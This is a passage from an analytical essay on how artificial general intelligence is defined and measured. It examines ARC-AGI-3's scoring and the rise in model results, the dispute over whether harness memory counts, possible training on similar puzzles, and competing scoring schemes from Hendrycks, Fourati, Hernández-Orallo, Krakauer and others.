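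About ten people tried each game. If at least two of them completed every level, the game could enter the benchmark. Otherwise the designers revised it or dropped it. So the figure of 100% is a result of how the foundation selected the games, and a game can pass even if most people fail it. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of solving a certain game. The probability that at least two out of ten people solve it is

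1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62,

so most games of that difficulty would get in.

The foundation published results for the 25 public games, which it intentionally made easier than the others. People completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only six of the games were completed by more than half of their players.

| Game | Players | Completed every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
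| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

These figures probably understate what people could learn. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20, so many seem to have given up rather than run out of time. They could earn another $5 by moving on to an easier game. Many also came close to finishing. In bp35, seven of the twelve players who failed had completed seven or eight of the nine levels.

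Even so, the results matter for any definition that refers to what "a human" can do. People succeed in every game if the standard is what at least one or two of them can do, because the foundation removed the games that didn't meet it, but a typical visitor to the testing centre succeeded less than half the time. The first standard pools the abilities of different people, as do DiG-bench and Hassabis's list of human achievements.

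The slogan has misled at least one commentator, Alberto, who wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July that people reliably score above 90% on the benchmark. That month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published recordings that the average tester scored 48%. This is somewhat higher than the share of completed games because the benchmark gives credit for each level.

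The earlier tests used similar rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every puzzle, but pooling their results made little difference in that case because each had a nearly perfect score alone. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two had to solve it.

### Ten actions against a hundred

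A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it uses compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)².

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that needs 20 scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that a program cannot score well by trying one thing after another until something works.

At launch in March, "human actions" meant the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation soon replaced this with the median number among players who completed the level. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, and a model needs 40. The model scores (24/40)² = 36% under the old rule and (30/40)² = 56% under the new one.

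ARC Prize gives two reasons for revising the scoring. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the second-best player, however well someone played after that. Also, no level could count for more than 100%, so a player who beat the human figure easily on every level but one would still end up below 100%. The foundation raised the maximum for each level to 115%, which lets a player make up for one slightly inefficient level. (The formula in the technical report puts the limit on the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

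Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Take a model that matches people on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. It scores

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%,

although it completed four levels out of five.

The new baseline leaves out everyone who did not complete the level, so it does not represent the average person. By the last level of bp35, only two of the 14 players remained, and the comparison is with one of those two. On the hardest levels, a model therefore has to match the better players, who may be different people in different games.

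The score is also narrower than Chollet's definition. His formula divides by priors and experience together, while the benchmark counts only actions within the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would score the same as one that had never seen anything like them if both used the same number of actions. A model can also write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without losing points.

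### From under 1% to 100%

No leading model reached 1% at launch. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models also stayed below 1%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, these two often identified what a single action did but not how the whole game worked, and they mistook new games for familiar ones. People made a similar mistake in the disguised games, where false pictures misled them.

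Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the private games the foundation uses for commercial models. A standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a provider adapter lets a model use its company's system for remembering what it has done.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
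| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the foundation's 4 December announcement. The foundation also runs a competition for offline systems with published code. Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%. A year earlier, Tufa Labs had won a small preview competition with 12.58% by training a network to predict which actions would change the picture. Nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize.

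ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the provider adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that models might solve the games but need many more actions than people. It found instead that leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

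Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In one game it shortened a whole plan to a line about which coloured bars to extend or retract, and in what order. It seems to have worked from an explicit description of the rules, like the EMPA program, which learned coloured-block games by building theories of them.

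Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. According to the technical report, efficiency could also refer to time, computation or risk, but the foundation chose to count only actions. If the score had counted dollars, people would still have been far ahead in September.

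### Whether memory belongs to the model

A difference of up to 48 percentage points between two harnesses makes it less clear what the benchmark measures. The original harness kept a model's written replies available for the next move, but not its private reasoning. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore working out each game almost from scratch on every move.

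OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarize a conversation when it gets too long, which it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the private games, which are harder, so comparing the two scores, as news coverage did, is misleading. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

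The foundation set strict rules because it wanted to compare all models under the same conditions and worried that a clever harness would contain the intelligence of its designers. As evidence, the technical report describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses using only three of the public games. With one harness, the older model Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

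This example does not support that conclusion very well. Neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the report names, so the harness apparently carried over to one unfamiliar game and not to another. People also found bp35 much harder. Of 14 people, 2 completed it, while 6 of 12 completed tr87. The difference may be due as much to the games as to the harness.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and cost are reported with the results. Since September the foundation has published both kinds of score.

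The version with memory seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move. A person who could keep only short written notes would probably have done badly too, and we would blame the conditions rather than the person's intelligence. The results at different reasoning settings also support this. Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much it was allowed to reason, but always between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. This suggests that much of the extra reasoning had gone into recovering what the model had already worked out.

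The standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can judge which of its findings are worth writing down. The foundation also tested Astra in a harness where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the guards' movements. The human testers had neither a computer nor a notepad, so the foundation treats the results from this harness as the work of the model and its tools together.

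### Whether the labs trained on similar puzzles

Better memory explains only part of the rise, because scores with the standard harness also rose from under 1% to 81.2% in about nine months. Scores may also have risen because AI companies trained their models on games of this kind.

The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, perhaps by accident. A company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and then train on the successful solutions. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the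 name of the test. The model's training data therefore evidently included ARC material, though this doesn't show that anyone had trained it to do well on the test.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only a few games and deliberately made the private ones different. But Opus 5 was the first major model Anthropic developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's gain.

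One way to check is to try the same models on different puzzles. Guanghan Ning's test Witness is named after a 2016 video game in which players draw a line through a grid from start to finish. Hidden rules decide which lines are valid, and a rejected line shows the player which cells broke a rule. In July, Ning found that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was the result to expect from training on puzzles of the same genre.

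Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a single bad result could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while doing far worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader but smaller gains on Witness.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, published a fuller comparison in September. They tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each, with a harness that describes the board in text and lets the model keep a list of its hypotheses about the rules. Their main score applies the foundation's formula to the first five levels.

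| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness score, first five levels | Share of all Witness levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 23% |

Both companies' newer models improved on both tests, but far more on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its main Witness score was only a fifth higher. This fits Ning's suspicion, but the same improvement may also raise scores by different amounts on the two tests. Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. A model scores almost nothing there until it can work out the goal of a game, and then its score can jump. On Witness it is always clear that the task is to draw a valid path, so even a weak model can make some progress.

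Astra also improved more on the later, longer levels of Witness than the main score reflects. It completed 10 of its 85 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none, and Astra's score over all 20 levels was more than three times Sol's.

The models' main difficulty was finding the rules. On a separate set of eight Witness games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to discover the rules and 97.8 when Ning and colleagues told it the rules. When told the rules, it solved all five levels in every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro had shown the same pattern on the text games of DiG-bench.

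Ning and colleagues also directly tested the effect of practice on similar puzzles. They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 games whose rules did not appear in the private set. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of about four percentage points on four tests of discovery and reasoning built by other researchers. An even smaller model did not improve.

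So training on similar puzzles can also make a system better at unfamiliar tasks. A person who has spent years playing puzzle games would probably also do better at the foundation's testing centre, partly because of habits that help with other puzzles. But Chollet's definition counts this practice as a prior, and the more of it a system has had, the less we can infer about its intelligence from its skill. The benchmark's score does not account for practice, and outsiders do not know how much the leading models have had. Astra uses actions more efficiently than the median player, but we therefore cannot say whether it is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

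### Learning these games and learning anything

In the spring, Chollet said that rapid improvement on the benchmark would mean real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When the improvement came, ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but not AGI, and pointed out that it had said from the start a perfect score would not prove AGI.

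That is consistent with the foundation's definition, which refers to any skill a person can acquire. The games are small and turn-based, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. Learning to run a restaurant or calm a frightened child is very different. People also had to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes, so the benchmark contains no skill that takes people weeks to learn.

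But we can't dismiss the result as we might dismiss Deep Blue's. Chollet wrote in 2019 that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks, and he and his colleagues designed ARC-AGI-3 as such a task. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* also argued that AI models reason well only in domains where they already have enough knowledge, whereas human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. The games were supposed to require almost no domain knowledge. Five months later a model was playing them more efficiently than the median person who completed each level. Either the models' reasoning depends less on knowledge than the paper claimed, or they had acquired a lot of knowledge about games like these.

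The same uncertainty applies to people. The designers built the games from expectations that every infant acquires and removed any games that people could not solve. Human success on the rest shows that people learn quickly when a task suits their priors, which nobody disputes, but not how they would do on tasks built from different expectations. It therefore has little bearing on LeCun's claim that people are specialized. A benchmark of equally short games with unfamiliar regularities might favour machines from the start, and people might never work out the rules.

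Results on tests by other designers are therefore better evidence of a model's breadth than a few more points on ARC-AGI-3, and those results are mixed. Leading models solve only about a quarter of the Witness levels, although we don't know how ordinary people would do, because the human players were members of Ning's team. On Learn2Play Bench and Earthborne Rangers, the strongest models have done better than typical human players. Companies are unlikely to have trained their models specifically for all of these tests, so part of what the models learned is probably general, at least among games.

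### The gap that the next test looks for

The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, the benchmark will test the "invention gap", the foundation's term for tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

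The foundation openly says that it changes its target, because each benchmark is supposed to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. Critics of AI sceptics have long complained that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, but the foundation's definition of AGI has not changed. Each benchmark samples a small part of what people can learn, so it makes sense to sample a different part once models have mastered the first.

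If designers look for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, every new benchmark will show a large gap at release, even if such tasks have become rare. The scores then measure how well models do on the hardest remaining tasks, but not how much of what people can do those tasks make up. A representative sample of what people learn to do would measure that better, though it would be much harder to build and to agree on.

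How long each benchmark lasts gives a rough idea of whether the gap is closing. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025. The best commercial model had reached 37.6% on it by that December (ARC Prize, 2025), and leading models were above 90% by July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months before Astra scored 99.9%. This suggests that tasks that are easy for people but hard for models are getting harder to find, or at least that models catch up on each new kind of task more quickly.

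A test of invention may also be hard to reconcile with the rule that at least two of about ten ordinary people must solve every task. Few people have ever had an idea that nobody had before, and those who did usually needed years of preparation. Tasks that a visitor to the testing centre can solve in 20 minutes may not require much invention. But if only exceptional people can solve the tasks, the benchmark will be closer to Hassabis's standard, under which an AI would have to match Einstein, than to Chollet's original idea of a test that almost anyone could pass.

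## Scoring AI against a map of human abilities

A more representative test would need an account of what people can do. Psychologists have spent a century building one, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a scoring scheme. The paper counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This definition uses the human-range sense of generality and applies it mostly to performance.

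### Ten areas with ten points each

The scheme follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The model comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at remembering word lists also tend to remember stories better than their overall results would predict, both tests probably draw on a memory ability. The model has three levels, with the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this model.

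Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten areas and gave each a tenth of the total.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
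| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly multiply 9 × 10 × 11 | 3 | 3 |
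| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The 57% is the newest score Hendrycks and colleagues have published, and in August 2026 their website still listed only these two models. GPT-5 is no longer a good guide to the state of AI. On Epoch AI's index, which sums up a model's capability in one number, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) infer from the scores that AI is about halfway to AGI and that the rest will take mostly ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives AI a 50% chance of scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

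His first date is close to a linear extrapolation. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would rise another 38 points by about September 2028. But three areas (speed and both kinds of long-term memory) showed no gain over that period, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. If those areas didn't improve, the total could not exceed 77%, even with full marks in all the others.

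Whether they have stayed there depends partly on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions", which use one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. A system that saves notes could pass the task of recalling yesterday's shopping list, but they would prefer a model that keeps learning from experience. The same problem came up earlier with ARC-AGI-3, where scores depended heavily on whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning.

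### What a map of differences leaves out

Factor analysis works only on differences between people, so a question that everyone answers correctly can't be used to identify an ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that test designers therefore omit such questions. An ability that every healthy adult has, such as knowing that a cup behind a book still exists, may never appear on the map, even though a machine could lack it. The same is true of the expectations that helped players most in the disguised video games, such as the expectation that things that look alike behave alike.

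Hendrycks and colleagues partly fill this gap by testing common sense and the ability to tell whether events in a video are physically possible. But common sense is worth only two points out of 100. They also chose these additions by judgement, so the long record of research behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model does not show that their list is complete.

The definition leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than the body. It also leaves out independent action. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition does not state whether doing well when prompted is enough. A system might answer every question about running a small business and still be unable to run one for a month without instructions.

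Learning counts for little in this score compared with Chollet's rival measure, skill-acquisition efficiency. On a generous count, 15 of the 100 points are for learning: ten for storing new memories, four for discovering rules and one for adapting to an unstated sorting rule. A system that earned none of these points could still score 85%.

### Whether any adult would score 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues say they test abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined abilities of all such people. But they also say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. The sample questions include the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and a calculus problem. In another task, the test-taker must watch for repeats in a stream of pictures and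 a stream of sounds at the same time.

Suppose 80% of well-educated adults would get full marks in each of the ten areas. If the abilities were independent, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) would get full marks in all ten. The abilities correlate, so the true share would be higher, but many adults would still fall short in at least one area. The published score tables cover only the two models, so we do not know what a typical graduate would score. It might be 80% or 90%, so a score of 57% does not mean 57% of an ordinary educated person's score.

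Some adults would also fail a whole area. A blind graduate would lose all ten points for visual processing and four more for visual working memory, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Full marks may be a reasonable goal for engineers, but not everyone we call generally intelligent could get them.

### One zero among high scores

A total also hides how the points are distributed. Suppose one system scores 90, 90, 90 and 0 in four areas, while another scores 65 in all four. The first has the higher ordinary average, 67.5 against 65. To calculate the geometric mean, we multiply the four scores and take the fourth root:

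- (90 × 90 × 90 × 0)^(1/4) = 0
- (65 × 65 × 65 × 65)^(1/4) = 65

The even system now wins easily. The uneven one would overtake it if its fourth score rose to 25.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They note that a system with a total of 90% and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the average itself, because he thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

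AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores in the n areas. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values of p penalize weak areas even more. Fourati's final score, which he calls the area under the curve, is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | p = −1 | Area under the curve |
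|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(He uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the current version of the definition.)

GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, because it scores zero on memory storage. It comes out at 16 only because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formulas from breaking down. With a ten-thousandth instead, it would be about 25. The final score depends much less on this choice and would still be about 22 with a true zero.

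The final score is very sensitive to the weakest area, though. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the final score under his formula would more than double, from 24% to about 55%. He regards such disproportionate gains as a sign that the measure finds bottlenecks. He also cites the closeness of the 24% to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, but the two percentages measure different things, so the match may well be a coincidence.

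A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on where we draw the boundaries between areas. Suppose we combine memory storage (0 out of 100) and retrieval (40) into one area, long-term memory, with a score of 20. GPT-5's ordinary average rises only from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54 because none of the nine remaining areas has a score of zero. Dividing the areas more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied geometric means within each area, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70 to 19 or 5, depending on the weights, and its auditory score fell from 60 to almost nothing. A person who cannot keep a beat would also score badly by this method if the map were detailed enough.

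Fourati is right that strength in one area cannot always make up for weakness in another, since being excellent at calculus does not help anyone remember a customer's name. But this doesn't mean every area is essential to general intelligence. A strict geometric mean would give the blind graduate zero. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored slightly above average on an intelligence test. He could reason about the problem in front of him but could not have learned a new profession. Whether his amnesia was a gap in his general intelligence depends on whether we mean the ability to perform or the ability to learn, and we cannot settle that by choosing a formula for averaging scores.

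### Success on everything up to a certain difficulty

The proposal of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues from 2021, to measure generality separately from capability, avoids dividing tasks into areas. They start from the curve of an agent's success rate against difficulty, whose area is its capability, Ψ. They also define a "spread", S, which measures how far that curve departs from a clean drop from complete success to complete failure:

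S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫₀^∞ h ψ(h) dh.

As before, h is difficulty and ψ(h) is the success rate. Generality is 1/S, so an agent with a smaller spread S is more general.

We can apply this to a comparison like that of scores of 90, 90, 90 and 0 with four scores of 65. Suppose each of the four areas has the same number of tasks at every level of difficulty.

- The even system solves every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. Its capability is 3, M is 4.5, and its spread is √(9 − 9) = 0.
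- The uneven system solves every task up to difficulty 4 in three areas and nothing in the fourth. Its success rate is therefore 75% up to difficulty 4. Its capability is 4 × 0.75 = 3, M is 6, and its spread is √(12 − 9) ≈ 1.7.

The two systems are equally capable, but the one that performs evenly across areas is far more general. We could tell this without knowing where the boundaries between the areas lie, because failures on easy tasks would reveal the other's weakness.

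Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter puzzles from the C-Test. Two of the programs were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult puzzles based on regular steps through the alphabet but failed much easier ones based on other patterns. In another test, 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible while going through a maze. About 13% of them did relatively worse on the easier mazes. No common factor explained more than about an eighth of the differences in the maze results, yet some individuals were very general. A person can therefore be general in this sense even when the population shows no strong general factor.

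A system that can do every trivial task but nothing harder has perfect generality on this measure, so the figure means little without the capability score. The measure would also be hard to apply to the ten areas, because we would have to decide whether repeating a rhythm is harder than solving a calculus problem. For most people the rhythm is easier, but GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for rhythm. Its generality will be low if we rank tasks by how many people can do them, because it fails some of the easiest, but it may look much more general if we rank them by how many AI models can do them.

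### Whether AI models' scores rise together

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a counterpart of g in AI models by analysing the published results of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical of g in people. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66%.

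Part of the pattern is progress, because models from 2025 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. One combination of the scores still accounted for 77% of the remaining differences, so some models were better than others of the same age across all five tests. A shared way of reasoning could explain this, but so could some companies using more computing power, or the models learning from much the same text.

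Krakauer also believes that the common factor is weakening as models specialize. On four of the tests, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. These figures come from only eight, seven and four models respectively, and he says four are too few to confirm a second factor. Many of the later models also scored close to full marks on the older tests, which leaves only small differences for a common factor to explain. When he analysed the models from all periods together, the share was still 93%.

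After he subtracted the common factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as further evidence of specialization, with competing abilities that the general factor had masked. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five tests have almost equal weight in the factor, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test has to be offset by negative remainders on others. With five tests of equal variance, the average correlation would be −1/4 even without specialization. The groupings he found may still be real, since competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

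Even a very strong common factor would not show that a model is general. Like g, it describes only differences among those tested, and models do not differ on tasks they all fail. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model did, a memory test could not correlate with anything, and factor analysis would miss the largest gap in the profile, just as it misses abilities that all people share. A common factor helps predict one score from another. If a new model does very well on four of Krakauer's tests, we can expect it to do well on the fifth, but it may not be able to remember a conversation or find its way through a maze.

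### A museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that tests of general ability make the same mistake as a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. When the monster Grover opens a door there marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside. A set of test questions cannot represent everything either, because it is finite, someone chose it, and it reflects a particular time and place.

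They set AGI aside and discuss two tests that researchers used to measure general vision and general language understanding. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, was supposed to cover the world of objects, but about 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The designers of the language test GLUE chose its tasks from about 30 suggestions by colleagues, partly based on whether the data had a suitable licence. In 2021 Microsoft called a high score on GLUE's successor, a set of eight English text tasks, an important milestone towards general AI.

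The argument refutes any claim to have tested unrestricted generality. It is weaker against a claim about a defined set of tasks, because a sample can represent a much larger set. If we draw 400 tasks at random from the set and a system solves 80% of them, it can very probably solve between 76% and 84% of the whole set, whether the set contains ten thousand tasks or ten billion. Raji and colleagues want tests for specific, well-described tasks, and they say that a real test of general abilities would choose its tasks systematically or on the basis of a theory of those abilities.

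Hendrycks and colleagues meet that last demand better than ImageNet or GLUE did, because they start from a theory and say whose abilities they mean. They describe the tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. This means a company cannot simply train its model on the answers, but also that different people may grade the same model differently. They did not draw their tasks at random from what educated adults can do, so no one can calculate a margin of error. They also concede that their examples are in English and favour some cultures over others, and that other weights would be reasonable.

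GPT-5's result is therefore evidence about its performance in these ten areas, with these weights. It is much weaker evidence about the share of human abilities that GPT-5 has, because estimating that share would require sampling from a list of everything people can do or learn, and nobody has such a list.

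## Two proposals of 2026: declare the standard met, or drop it

Even a very well-educated person can do only a small part of what people can do collectively. In February 2026 two groups of researchers started from this fact and came to opposite conclusions. One group argued that AI already has general intelligence, because we should not ask more of a machine than we ask of a person. The other argued that nothing has general intelligence, not even people, and that researchers should aim for something else.

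### The standard we apply to one another

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made the first case in a commentary in Nature. In an account for the University of California, Johnson lists four things that they think general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection. Experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- Universality. Nobody can do every cognitive task, and people cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.
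- Likeness to people. The human brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence. A system need not surpass people.

What general intelligence does require, on their view, is enough breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. There is no exact threshold, but people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

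1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines in the same way.
3. Current language models give us stronger evidence than most people do.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, where a machine tries to pass for a person. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. The second tier includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argue that models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026.

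The argument assumes that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran singled out this step in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. LeCun and Hassabis had been arguing about that view since December, so it was not remote from AI research. But Chen also states the conclusion conditionally, saying that current models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. LeCun could accept this and conclude that neither people nor current models have it.

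### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on the same page that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test. To store a reply to every possible message of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50, the table would need 50^1,000 entries, or about 10^1,699. Maudlin grants that nobody could build it, but argues that it would give all the right answers without being intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in giving the right answers.

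That is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker one to using behaviour as evidence of it. A real model is far too small to store an answer to every question, so it must produce most of its answers in some other way, and we cannot judge from the example of the table whether that way is intelligent. Maudlin argues, more usefully, that we should consider everything we know about how an answer was produced. We think less of an exam paper if we learn that the student had a phone. For a model, we need to know whether the answer was already in its training data.

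Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, sees a different asymmetry. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, but engineers know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what they do. However, a full explanation at one level does not rule out an explanation at another. The voltages in Deep Blue's circuits explained every move it made, but it was also searching for good moves. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent.

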